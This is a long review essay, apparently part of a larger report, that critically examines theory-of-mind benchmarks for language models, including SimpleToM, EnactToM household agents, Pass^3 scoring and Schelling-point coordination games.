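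Saxena and colleagues tested three small open models on SimpleToM and other benchmarks. The gap was clearest in Llama-3.1-8B, which correctly judged what a character was aware of 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's next action correctly only 28.9% of the time. Its overall score of 51.5% is far from its accuracy on either type of question.

They compared the reminder with two other kinds of help. One was to show the model an answered question about somebody's next action, taken from another story of the same kind. The other was test-time training, which uses the same answered question to adjust the model just before it faces the new one. The researchers attach a small set of extra weights to the top quarter of the model's layers and leave the original weights alone. They then take three training steps to reduce

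$$-\log\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{right}}+p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers. This makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one. After the model has answered the new question, they reset the extra weights.

The table gives accuracy on the questions about the next action and about whether it was reasonable.

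| Help | Llama-3.1-8B: action | reasonable? | GPT-oss-20B: action | reasonable? | Qwen2.5-7B: action | reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 26.2% | 69.6% | 3.1% | 50.7% | 74.0% |
| Reminder | 63.2% | 34.0% | 74.8% | 17.6% | 62.0% | 85.4% |
| Answered example | 66.0% | 14.0% | 73.4% | 26.8% | 60.5% | 45.4% |
| Test-time training | 37.1% | 26.4% | 71.4% | 5.3% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
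| Reminder and training | 69.7% | 33.7% | 77.3% | 18.7% | 66.4% | 86.4% |

The reminder accounts for most of Llama's improvement at predicting actions. It added 34 points, and training on top of it added 6.5 more.

On questions about actions, the answered example helped Llama about as much as the reminder did, but it nearly halved Llama's score on questions about whether actions were reasonable. This may be because the right answer in the example is always what someone would do if nothing were wrong. Llama could have learned to prefer such answers without tracking what anyone knows, which wouldn't help it judge reasonableness. Training on the same example has the same weakness. Saxena and colleagues also tried examples from other kinds of story, but acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a learned preference for certain answers.

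A higher score after training or prompting shows that a model can do more with help than its unaided score suggests, but the help may have supplied knowledge the model didn't have. If the score doesn't rise, that shows only that this particular help didn't work. For example, Qwen's score on Hi-ToM stayed at 40.7% after training but rose to 60.6% when the prompt included answered questions about the same story. A researcher who had tried only training might have concluded that Qwen lacked the capacity.

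The reminder is the best evidence here that the models have an ability they don't use, because it repeats the model's own answer. But even with the reminder, Llama and GPT-oss scored far below 50% on whether the action was reasonable. Saxena and colleagues also used DynToM, a benchmark that follows two people's changing mental states through five scenes. They gave the models a table of the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene, but Llama scored only 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%, where guessing would score about 14%. Neither explanation fits all of these results.

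### How general is the gap?

The size of the gap depends on how researchers collect the answers. Gu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on predicting the next action and 54.6% on judging whether an action was reasonable. Saxena and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of the words in each option and chose the option with the highest total, rather than having the model write an answer. This method tends to favour short options. It also seems to have left the models no room to reason before answering SimpleToM's questions, a particular handicap for GPT-oss, which OpenAI designed as a reasoning model.

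Other benchmarks show a much smaller gap. On OpenToM, it ranged from 8.5 points for Qwen to slightly below zero for GPT-oss. On DynToM, Qwen scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions. But a model can have a small gap because it does poorly on both kinds of question. GPT-oss scored only 35.1% and 35.9% on the two kinds in OpenToM.

These comparisons are also less closely matched than SimpleToM's. For OpenToM, Saxena and colleagues compared questions about a character's attitude with questions such as how full a basket is from someone's point of view. A model could do well on one kind and badly on the other for many reasons. SimpleToM's three questions all concern the same fact, which makes its gap easier to interpret, but it is only one benchmark. The largest of the three models has 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to frontier systems.

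### Adults have the gap too

Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) argued in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* that adults "do not reliably use" their theory of mind to interpret what other people do. Adult participants played a game in which a "director", sitting on the other side of a grid of objects, told them which ones to move. The director couldn't see some of the objects. In one round, the director asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette they could both see. The participant also knew about a hidden roll of sticky tape, which the director couldn't have meant.

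In *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016), participants tried to move an object hidden from the director in 30% of cases where it fit the director's description, and 71% of them did so at least once in four tries. Nobody made this mistake when the hidden object didn't fit the description. Making the director's ignorance more obvious didn't help, even when participants hid the object in a bag themselves.

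A better prompt did help in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (Wang, Ciranova and colleagues, 2020), which used a later version of the game. Students who were told only to consider the director's perspective chose the hidden object 55.8% of the time. The rate was 5.5% among students who also heard one worked example, which explained that the director couldn't see the shortest torch and so must mean the next shortest. In a second experiment, explaining what the director must mean helped, but warning people off the hidden object had no significant effect.

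The models followed much the same pattern, gaining little from a general instruction to consider mental states and a lot from a specific one. The students already had a theory of mind but weren't using it until they saw the worked example.

But a prompt can improve scores without leading to any reasoning about minds. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people did much better when told to ignore every slot with a grey background than when told to consider the director's perspective. The grey slots were the ones the director couldn't see, so people could answer correctly by following the rule without thinking about the director.

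Hawkins and Goodman explain the original mistakes more charitably. A speaker who knows that some objects are hidden would normally be precise and say "the cassette". A listener who expects this will take "the tape" to mean the object that best fits those words, which is the roll. When they repeated the experiment with the scripted instructions, participants chose the hidden object in 43% of cases. This fell to 24% when directors could use their own words, and to 10% without the two most confusing pairs of objects. Some of the mistakes therefore came from reasoning about the speaker rather than from forgetting the speaker's point of view.

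One could defend the language models in a similar way. A story that opens with mouldy crisps suggests that the mould will matter, so a reader might expect Mary to find it. The human answers to SimpleToM count against this defence, because people's scores fell much less than the models' did from the first question to the other two. That comparison covers only 50 stories, with one person's answer to each question.

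People therefore show the gap too, though under different conditions. The students tested by Wang and colleagues had about four seconds to respond to a spoken instruction, while the models had two written sentences and no time limit. There is also far more independent evidence, from everyday behavior, that the students understand other minds. A model's 99% on awareness could come from always answering "no", so an improvement after a reminder is weaker evidence that it had the competence all along.

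## What happens when household agents must act on what their partners know?

A model can say what Mary will do with her mouldy crisps without acting itself. In EnactToM, the simulated household from the bowl example, a model has to carry objects, open furniture and send messages, and it succeeds only if the house ends up in the right state. Juneja and colleagues, who published the benchmark in May 2026, tested seven frontier models on its hard tasks. All seven scored 0.0% at acting, but they averaged 45.0% on belief questions about the same tasks.

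Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, cite the 0.0% as a sign that models can report a partner's beliefs without being able to use them, but they don't mention how Juneja and colleagues measured it. The 0.0% counts only tasks that a model solved in all three runs, while the 45.0% is an average over single runs. When both are measured the same way, the gap is still large on the hard tasks but disappears on the easier ones.

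### What the agents are given

Besides the room limits and message caps, every task has a turn limit, which averages about 19. Most tasks (220) have three agents, and 78 have two. All agents in a task read the same general description, such as "reset the house for inspection". Each agent also gets private facts with the specifics, which can include a warning that a handle works backwards.

The private facts never specify whom an agent should inform or when. In early versions, some included instructions like "ask agent_1 to open the fridge", and the agents got near-perfect scores by following them, without having to consider what anyone knew. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed the rule against such hints, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

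The agents have a shared goal in every task. In half of the tasks, individual agents also have private goals, so they must divide their turns and messages between the shared goal and their own. Juneja and colleagues write that the private goals don't directly conflict with the shared one. However, in two of the failures they describe, the team needs a fridge open and one agent's private goal is to have it closed.

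### Turning knowledge into something a planner can check

An AI coding agent writes the tasks. It starts with the goal, in a standard language for planning problems called PDDL, and then writes the description and the private facts to match. A goal can combine physical conditions with the $K$ formulas introduced earlier. Suppose $b$ means "the bowl is on the table" and $c$ means "the cabinet is open". One goal is then

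$$b \wedge K_0(K_1(b)) \wedge c$$

The bowl must be on the table, agent 0 must know that agent 1 knows this, and the cabinet must be open.

An ordinary planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. It works with plain facts that are either true or false, and it can't interpret $K$. Researchers in epistemic planning, which is planning with goals about knowledge, often solve this by compilation. As *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) explains, they translate a restricted kind of epistemic problem into an ordinary one, so that fast existing planners can solve it. EnactToM's compiler does this in four steps:

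1. It replaces each piece of knowledge with a plain fact. Here, $k_1$ stands for "agent 1 knows $b$", $k_0$ for "agent 0 knows $b$", and $k_{01}$ for "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows $b$".
2. It adds an "observe" action. If the bowl is on the table and agent 1 is in the room, this action makes $k_1$ true.
3. It adds "inform" actions. If $k_1$ is true and agent 1 has a message token left, one of these actions makes $k_0$ true and another makes $k_{01}$ true. Each uses up a token.
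4. It gives agent 1 two tokens, which is its message budget, and replaces the goal with $b$, $k_1$, $k_{01}$ and $c$.

The Fast Downward planner then searches for a plan that solves the compiled problem. In one such plan, agent 1 puts the bowl on the table, observes it there, tells agent 0 where it is, and uses its second message to tell agent 0 that it knows. Another agent opens the cabinet. Finding any such plan proves that the compiled problem is solvable.

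The compiled problem simplifies how knowledge works. If agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows where the bowl is, then agent 0 must also know where it is, because nobody can know something false. The compiled version treats $k_{01}$ and $k_0$ as separate, unlinked facts. The example plan uses a message for each, although $k_0$ isn't part of the compiled goal and, in English, "I can see the bowl on the table" would convey both. Some other compilers are more careful, such as one by Muise and colleagues, described in *What you get is what you see* (2019), which adds extra effects to each action to keep beliefs consistent.

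The compiler also leaves out inference. Juneja and colleagues give an example with four agents in a line, where each can send one message to a neighbour. The goal is for agent 0 to know that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows that agent 3 knows where a box is. Agent 1 sees the box and tells agent 2, who tells agent 3. Agent 0 receives no message and has to work out what the others must have done. But under EnactToM's rule that knowledge comes only from observation or messages, agent 0 never knows. (The example has a K-depth of 4, although Juneja and colleagues say they stop at 3.)

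A more general limitation is that the planner has access to everyone's private facts at once. It can therefore prove that a plan exists without showing that agents who each know only part of the situation could find it. Compiled planners had related problems before EnactToM. Huang, Fang and colleagues noted in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018) that existing compiled planners produced only linear plans, which can't branch depending on what an agent discovers. These planners also couldn't represent a belief like "it goes on cabinet 40 or cabinet 43", which is the kind of uncertainty a household agent faces.

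### Which tasks get in

Two language models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2, score each task from 0 to 1 on eight criteria, including that every agent is necessary and that the private facts don't give away a strategy. A task needs an average of at least 0.65 with no score below 0.5, and both judges must approve it. Juneja and colleagues use two judges because GPT-5.2 rarely detected leaked strategies and Kimi-K2.5 accepted restrictions that made no difference to the task.

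Agents then attempt the task with all the private facts revealed to everyone, and any task they fail is discarded. Without this check, agents would have been unable to solve 51% of the generated tasks even with full information, so the planner's proof isn't enough on its own. The check helps separate failures in moving objects from failures caused by missing information. It can't show that the failures lie in theory of mind, because missing information also makes agents spend turns searching the house, and because the check doesn't control for planning skill or for who the partners are.

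Finally, the benchmark uses failed tasks to produce harder ones. Before writing a new task, the coding agent sees examples from the existing pool. Tasks that some or all of three target models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2) had failed make up 80% of these examples for the standard split and 90% for the hard split. The new tasks therefore tend to resemble those that models already fail. An appendix describes an additional filter, which accepts a task only if the target model fails it with partial information and passes it with full information.

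### The hidden cabinet

In one task, three agents have to put a picture frame on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knows the frame goes on cabinet 43 but may not enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows the frame is on a stool in a closet but may not enter the closet. Agent 2 knows neither fact but can enter both places. Agent 0 should therefore tell agent 2 about the cabinet at once.

Instead, agent 0 spends its first turns looking for objects and sends no messages. On turn 5, agent 1 guesses that the frame belongs on cabinet 40 and tells agent 2 to fetch it and put it there. Agent 2 does this by turn 10 and reports back, and agent 1 replies that all the goals are complete. On turn 16, agent 0 asks agent 2 to move the frame to cabinet 43, but by then the episode is ending.

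Juneja and colleagues blame agent 0 for not foreseeing that agent 1 would guess. Agent 1 was also partly at fault, but its mistake was about its own knowledge rather than another agent's. It had no information about the cabinet, but it named one instead of asking, and later confirmed that the frame was in the right place.

The agents might have avoided this failure by following a simple rule of putting everything they know into their first message. The number of messages is limited, but Juneja and colleagues don't mention a limit on their length. An agent following this rule would need to know whom it can reach, but wouldn't have to consider what anyone else doesn't know. The judges are instructed to penalise tasks that consist purely of passing on facts. But without a score for an agent that follows the rule, it is hard to say how much theory of mind the tasks demand.

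### Counting three runs

Juneja and colleagues ran each model three times per task. They say each split has 150 tasks, but the published results can't come from all of them. For instance, Gemini-Pro's 62.5% on one measure would be 93.75 of 150 tasks. All the figures fit 40 tasks per split, 22 cooperative and 18 with private goals. The published margins of error also fit 40 tasks; they would be about half as large with 150.

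Three measures summarise the runs. The single-run average is the share of all attempts that succeed. Pass@3 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of the three runs, and Pass^3 is the share solved in all three. Pass^3 comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents in jobs like customer service, where a customer needs the agent to work every time. If a task has $n$ runs and $c$ of them succeed, the estimates for any $k$ runs are

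$$\text{Pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{Pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ is the average over tasks. With $n = k = 3$, a task adds to Pass^3 only if $c = 3$.

Gemini-Flash's results on the standard split show how far apart the measures can be. Its average was 42.5% (51 of 120 attempts), its Pass@3 was 70.0% (28 of 40 tasks) and its Pass^3 was 22.5% (9 tasks). These scores imply that it solved 9 tasks three times, 5 twice, 14 once and 12 never.

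If an agent has the same chance $p$ of solving every task, and its runs are independent, its Pass^3 will be about $p^3$, so an agent that succeeds half the time will score 12.5%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when some tasks are easier than others, Pass^3 is higher than the cube of the average success rate. For Gemini-Flash that cube is 7.7%, but it scored 22.5% because it could do some tasks reliably.

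On the hard split, the seven models' single-run averages at acting ranged from 3.3% to 8.3%, with a mean of 5.2%. If each model found all 40 tasks equally hard, averages this low would leave all seven with a zero on Pass^3 about 95% of the time. The 0.0% Pass^3 score therefore adds little to the 5.2% average, except to show that no model solved any task in all three runs. GPT-5.4 solved four tasks once each, and across all the models there were only two cases of a model solving the same task twice.

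A score of zero on only 40 tasks is also imprecise, since a model whose true Pass^3 was 7% would have about a 5% chance of getting it. Agents can be unreliable outside theory of mind, too. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents scored zero on Pass^3 for one category of tasks.

On the hard split, agents score much lower on acting than on answering when both are measured the same way. They score 5.2% on acting and 45.0% on answering in single runs, and 0% and 16.4% on Pass^3.

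### The gap appears only on the hard tasks

The table gives single-run averages. "Acting" is the share of attempts in which the team reached the physical goal, and "answering" is the score on belief questions at the end of the episode.

| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
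| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2* | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

*Some runs are missing for these models and count as failures.*

On the standard split, five of the seven models did at least as well at acting as at answering, while o3 and GPT-5.4-mini did worse at acting. The averages for both were about 19%. Juneja and colleagues conclude from the hard split that models can state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. The standard split, which they built in nearly the same way, doesn't support that as a general claim.

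Part of the gap between how well models act and how well they answer belief questions comes from how the tasks were chosen. The coding agent learned from tasks in which models had failed to act, whether or not they had answered the belief questions correctly. Choosing tasks this way will widen the gap even if models are no worse at acting in general. A benchmark developed from tasks in which models acted well but answered badly could show the opposite gap.

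More surprisingly, the models answered belief questions much better on the hard split. Between the two splits, acting scores fell by about 13 points and answering scores rose by about 26, so roughly two thirds of the new gap comes from better answers. Missing runs don't explain the rise, because the four models with complete runs show the same pattern. Selecting for failed actions doesn't obviously explain it either. The belief questions on the hard split may have been easier, but Juneja and colleagues don't discuss the rise.

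It is also hard to tell how good 45% is, because the paper gives no score for guessing or for an agent that assumes its partners know everything. In the one question the paper prints, an agent has to predict what agent 2 would report about the statement "cabinet 31 is open". The question already names the partner, the object and the statement, so the agent has little left to do except choose between true, false and unknown. Wagner and colleagues' complaint about written tests applies here too, since the agent doesn't have to work out whose knowledge matters.

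The questions also come at the end of the episode, after all the messages. In the hidden-cabinet task, agent 2 put the frame down on turn 10 and learned about cabinet 43 only on turn 16. It could have answered a question about the cabinet correctly at the end, so a right answer doesn't show that an agent had the information when it acted and failed to use it.

Acting also takes many more correct choices than answering does. If a task needs ten good decisions from the team, and each has a 75% chance of being right, the team will succeed only 5.6% of the time. Agents that usually take their partners' knowledge into account could therefore still have a 5% success rate.

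The hard split is still useful for improving these agents, because it contains tasks that some agents could solve when every agent had all the information, but that seven strong models almost never solved when the information was divided. However, it is poor evidence of how often agents fail on ordinary household tasks, for the same reason that ExploreToM's 9% was poor evidence about ordinary stories.

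Rankings on tests like this can also be unreliable. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered test questions against 18 models and found that the ranking of the models they evaluated depended heavily on which of the 18 they had filtered against. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked last at acting on what its partners know in EnactToM's standard split and first in the hard split. The scores on the hard split are so close that their order may be mostly noise.

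### Success doesn't require the nested knowledge

EnactToM counts a task as solved when its *physical* conditions hold at the end. The $K$ formulas are used only to generate the belief questions. In the bowl example, the team succeeds if the bowl is on the table and the cabinet is open at the end, even if agent 0 doesn't know what agent 1 knows.

A task's K-depth can therefore differ from the depth of reasoning needed to succeed. The hidden-cabinet task has a K-depth of 3, but agent 0 only needed the first-order realisation that agent 2 didn't know where the frame belonged. Across the benchmark, 109 tasks have a K-depth of 3 and 112 have a K-depth of 1, and the models did badly at every depth. This could mean that even shallow tasks are too hard for them, or that the deeper tasks don't demand deeper reasoning.

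Juneja and colleagues checked the depths of 50 tasks by hand and judged 49 valid. They asked whether the outermost agent in the $K$ formula had to rely on messages or inference because it couldn't see the fact itself. This is a reasonable check on the formula, but it doesn't establish that the team must satisfy the formula to succeed.

To keep tasks from being trivial, the coding agent's instructions require at least one physical action that depends on information another agent holds. They also suggest checking whether the agents could still succeed if all messages were removed from the solution. So most tasks probably require agents to share some information, as with cabinet 43. But that makes EnactToM mainly a test of whether agents pass on the right facts in time, and only weakly a test of higher-order theory of mind.

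### What went wrong in 40 failures

Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 of them (93%) to breakdowns in "epistemic coordination", meaning that agents failed to account for who knew what. They describe five patterns of breakdown but give separate counts for only three, which cover 19 of the 37 cases.

| Pattern | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a needed fact too late | 7 | Agent 0 mentions cabinet 43 after the frame is already on cabinet 40 |
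| Acting without telling the partner who needs to know | 8 | An agent opens a fridge and never mentions it |
| Wasting messages | 4 | An agent tries twice to reach a partner it can't contact, and sends its one reachable partner a less important fact |
| Mishandling private goals | not given | An agent announces that it will close the fridge, then does so, although the team needs it open |
| Ignoring a partner's limits | not given | An agent twice asks a partner to put a bowl in a kitchen the partner may not enter |

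Some of these look like clear failures to track a partner. The agent that wasted its messages knew which table a glass belonged on and tried to tell agent 0, but the system replied that it could message only agent 1. It wrote to agent 1 about a chest instead, then tried agent 0 again.

Other examples are less convincing. In the fridge case, the physical condition was met because the fridge was open, so the agent's silence about it can't have caused the failure by itself. The same agent wrote on turn 19 that the team still needed to find a bottle, which seems a more likely reason. The agent that closed the fridge had a private goal to have it closed, so it may have understood its partners but put its own goal first.

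How to interpret the kitchen example depends on what the asking agent could have known. Juneja and colleagues write that information about partners' limits was available in the shared context, but elsewhere they list room restrictions among the facts that agents receive privately. If the restriction in this example was private, the first request was an understandable mistake.

The audit's result also depends on how broadly one defines the category. Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 records of failures in other multi-agent systems, mostly for writing software, that earlier researchers had labelled as misalignment between agents. They kept a case only if it met four conditions, including that an agent had failed to take into account a partner's identifiable role, belief, knowledge or intention. Only 39 cases (16%) qualified. Two raters agreed on 17 of 18 records in a trial, whereas Juneja and colleagues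 report no check by a second rater. The 16% and the 93% aren't directly comparable, because Juneja and colleagues designed their tasks around missing information. But many failures that look like misunderstandings between agents turn out to be something else, or too unclear to classify.

### Predicting a partner can make things worse

If agents fail because they don't think enough about their partners, making them think more about them should help. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, using the same family of household simulators. A robot and a simulated human shared 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates to the kitchen. A language model controlled each one, and they couldn't send messages.

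The researchers could switch three kinds of help on or off. The first two worked only when the agents were in the same room. One let an agent see what its partner was doing, and the other automatically pooled what the two knew about the locations and states of objects. The third made an agent predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, which covered four models with every combination of the other two kinds of help. Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model. Pooling knowledge cut the time taken by up to 25% but hardly changed the success rate.

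In SimpleToM, by contrast, reminding a model of its own answer about Mary's awareness greatly improved its next answer. One likely reason for the difference is that the reminders were nearly always correct, while the predictions were often wrong. Even with complete information about the house, the two Llama models mispredicted the type of their partner's next action more than half the time. The prompt that asked for a prediction also described the partner's available actions, so this extra text may itself have affected the results.

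The study is only indirectly relevant to EnactToM. An agent can predict that a partner will walk to the kitchen without working out what the partner knows, and the study didn't ask its agents about beliefs. The tasks also gave agents no private facts to share, which may be why pooling knowledge made so little difference to success.

Telling a model how deeply to reason about its partner doesn't reliably change its behaviour either, at least for small models. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put two agents in a virtual room with two boxes. One agent knew which box held a reward and had to guide the other towards it or away from it, using movement, gaze, facial expressions and occasional speech. An agent that wants to mislead its partner should avoid walking straight to the reward, but instructions to model the partner's beliefs produced no consistent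 shift towards misleading behaviour. Many of the models struggled with more basic skills, such as giving signals that pointed in any clear direction, and some mostly chose the same box whatever their partner did. The largest model had about 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier systems.

### No human scores, and no newer models

Juneja and colleagues report no human scores for EnactToM. They say they exclude deeper tasks because coordination at that depth is hard even for humans, but they didn't test that claim. The planner and the full-information check both rely on knowledge that the agents don't have during the task. Without scores from a human team under the same restrictions, we can't tell whether 5% is far below what is achievable.

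*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, by Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, describes a related test that people did take. A model has to make a character believe something by moving objects and directing people, rather than by telling the character. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six frontier models to beat the human participants, though its performance was less robust when the context changed. So at least one model can choose actions for their effect on somebody's beliefs. However, the model is told which belief to produce in this test, whereas an agent in EnactToM has to notice for itself that a partner is missing information.

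EnactToM's results are also out of date. The newest OpenAI model in the table is GPT-5.4, and there is no Claude model, even though Claude Sonnet's failures helped shape the tasks. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which did well on Hi-ToM, came later. EnactToM's public code repository has no leaderboard or newer scores. Juneja and colleagues planned for this by designing the benchmark to generate new tasks from the failures of new models. But if each round again selects tasks that models fail, low scores on the newest tasks won't show whether models are improving. To find out, researchers would also need to run the new models on the old tasks, as Juneja and colleagues recommend.

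## Can models coordinate when each knows different things?

EnactToM's household agents had to search rooms and carry objects as well as keep track of their partners, so a failure could come from the household tasks or from the tracking. Text games remove the household tasks. In the simplest one, the players can't talk to each other.

### Picking the same word in silence

Suppose two people each choose a number from 1 to 100, without communicating, and win a prize if they choose the same one. All 100 ways to match are equally good, so standard game theory gives no reason to prefer any of them. Yet people often pick 1, 50 or 100, according to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026). An option that stands out, so that each player can expect the other to pick it, is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

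What the players know about each other can affect which option stands out. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses this in the Epistemic (A)symmetry Schelling Task, or EAST. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words in random order, and they win if they pick the same word. One word fits the first player's profession, one fits the second's, one fits both less closely, and one is a common word that fits neither. The players don't know how the words were chosen.

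In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are *fabric*, *scalpel*, *stitches* and *bicycle*. Rocca and colleagues expect a different answer in each of three conditions:

- **Both know each other's profession.** Fabric belongs to the tailor and scalpel to the surgeon, and nothing favours one over the other. Stitches belongs to both, so both should pick it.
- **Only the tailor knows.** The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so neither fabric nor stitches stands out. But the surgeon does know that the partner knows who they are, which makes scalpel the natural choice. The tailor should see this and pick scalpel too.
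- **Neither knows.** The tailor can't expect a stranger to think of fabric, and the surgeon can't expect one to think of scalpel. Both should ignore their own profession and pick the neutral word, bicycle.

The tailor and surgeon can coordinate in the second condition without second-order reasoning, although the condition seems to require the tailor to consider that the surgeon knows that the tailor knows. A surgeon who thinks only about surgery will pick scalpel anyway, and the tailor only has to guess that, so this condition mostly tests the tailor.

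### How often the models matched

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten scenarios, running each scenario in all three conditions with each of three prompts, for a total of 90 games per model. One prompt asked for the answer alone, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one told the model to think about what each player knew about the other.

Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word with its partner in nearly 100% of games in the first two conditions, whatever the prompt. Most of the other models did so in fewer than half of the games when both players knew, and in around 20–30% when only one did. When neither knew, most models scored 10–30% with the third prompt and almost always failed with the other two. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in this condition without the third prompt.

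Players who chose at random would match 25% of the time and match on the expected word about 6% of the time. Most models therefore did slightly better than chance in the second condition. Each model played only ten games per condition and prompt, so the difference between 20% and 30% is one game.

Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the errors in the players' written reasoning. When only the tailor knew the other player's profession, the tailor usually caused the failure by picking fabric or stitches. The most common errors were misjudging or ignoring what the partner knew. One tailor wrote that the surgeon "knows I'm a tailor", although the prompt had said the surgeon didn't know this.

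When neither knew, the main error was treating a private association as shared. One tailor picked fabric because it was the most "iconic" word for tailoring, although the partner had no reason to think about tailoring. When both knew, players made fewer errors, but some overcomplicated the game. One tailor rejected scalpel and stitches as too obvious, guessed that the surgeon would also think a step ahead, and chose fabric.

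Rocca and colleagues also found many lost games in which a model had correctly tracked what both players knew. They interpret this as a weakness in acting on correct inferences, as in the matrix games and SimpleToM. The evidence is weaker here because winning requires both players to make matching choices. If a surgeon reasons correctly and picks scalpel but the tailor picks fabric, the surgeon still loses, and its correct reasoning is counted among the failures.

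### Is the expected word the only rational one?

The expected word is a reasonable choice, but not the only rational one, because the prompt tells players only to match. If both know each other's profession and both pick scalpel, they win just as they would with stitches, but Rocca and colleagues count this as an accidental match. Two players could also win all 90 games by always picking the first word alphabetically, without considering what anyone knows.

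The stricter scoring is defensible because a player has no particular reason to expect a partner to use alphabetical order, whereas the expected words follow from what the prompt says about the players. It also filters out some matches that identical copies of a model may make just because they have the same habits.

The defence is weakest when neither player knows the other. *Bicycle* stands out because it has nothing to do with the other words, but anyone can see from the list that *stitches* also stands out, because it goes with both *fabric* and *scalpel*. In another scenario the words are *coral*, *algebra*, *school* and *bread*. The expected answer is *bread*, but *school* is just as ordinary. The low scores in this condition may therefore partly reflect scenarios with no clear right answer. Testing people would help settle this, but Rocca and colleagues haven't done so yet.

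It is also a problem that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, played the game and judged the reasoning. Its judging could have affected the error analysis, which Rocca and colleagues haven't formally checked against human ratings. It can't have affected the match rates, which come from simply comparing two words.

The more serious concern is that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, so the correct word is the one Gemini thought would fit both players. For example, the carpenter and the concert pianist are supposed to converge on *hammer*, presumably because a piano has hammers. A model that doesn't make this connection will fail, however well it tracks its partner's knowledge, while Gemini is likely to make it because it wrote the scenario. This advantage can't explain all the results, since Gemini still struggled when neither player knew the other.

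The conclusion that "only frontier models" succeed rests on one model. Rocca and colleagues tested ten Google models and four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Two of the ten scenarios pair a tailor with a surgeon and use nearly the same words. They call the work a pilot study and plan to expand it.

All the games were also self-play, in which a model is paired with copies of itself. Aharon and colleagues' results show that models can agree because they are similar, without reasoning about each other. The researchers gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. When simply told to pick an answer, the models they focused on agreed with each other more than the people did, although the models had no reason to try. When the instruction was to coordinate, this advantage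 shrank, and people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions.

More reasoning didn't help the models coordinate in that study. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often wrote longer and longer arguments and then chose something arbitrary, such as the first option in a shuffled list. Telling the models to pick the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their coordination to the human level or above. They had failed partly because they didn't identify what people find striking, which is a different skill from tracking what a partner knows.

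### Sharing facts and keeping secrets

Talking creates its own difficulties for agents, even though it should make coordination easier. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, studied a task in which three "directors" each see one side of a structure made of toy bricks and tell a builder how to copy it. In a control condition where everyone could see all three sides, a builder working alone finished with 92–93% of the bricks in place, while teams that had to talk finished with 40–46%.

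No one in those teams lacked information, so failing this kind of task doesn't necessarily mean failing to track what others know. The comparison also exaggerates how much talking hurts performance, because the lone builder was given a list of three legal moves at every step, based on the finished structure. The teams apparently got no such list.

Groups of people are also bad at pooling what they know. In a "hidden profile" experiment, each member of a group gets some facts that everyone shares and some that nobody else has, and the group needs the private facts to make the right decision. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of these experiments, which found that groups spend much more time on the shared facts than on the private ones and are much less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all have the full information.

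At work, people also have to keep some facts to themselves. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both skills in 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents each. In one, a manager, a human resources (HR) officer and a finance officer are planning layoffs. The HR officer knows that a certain employee is on protected leave and must not reveal it. Agents can post to the whole group or send private messages.

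Each agent gets a list of facts it may share and a list it must keep secret. Labels show which facts can go to the whole group and which are only for private messages. Each agent also gets a guide to which role knows about which subject, but it must work out what to ask. The manager, for example, knows only that it must find the earliest lawful date for the layoffs.

A judge model, GPT-5.2, reads each conversation and scores it on four measures:

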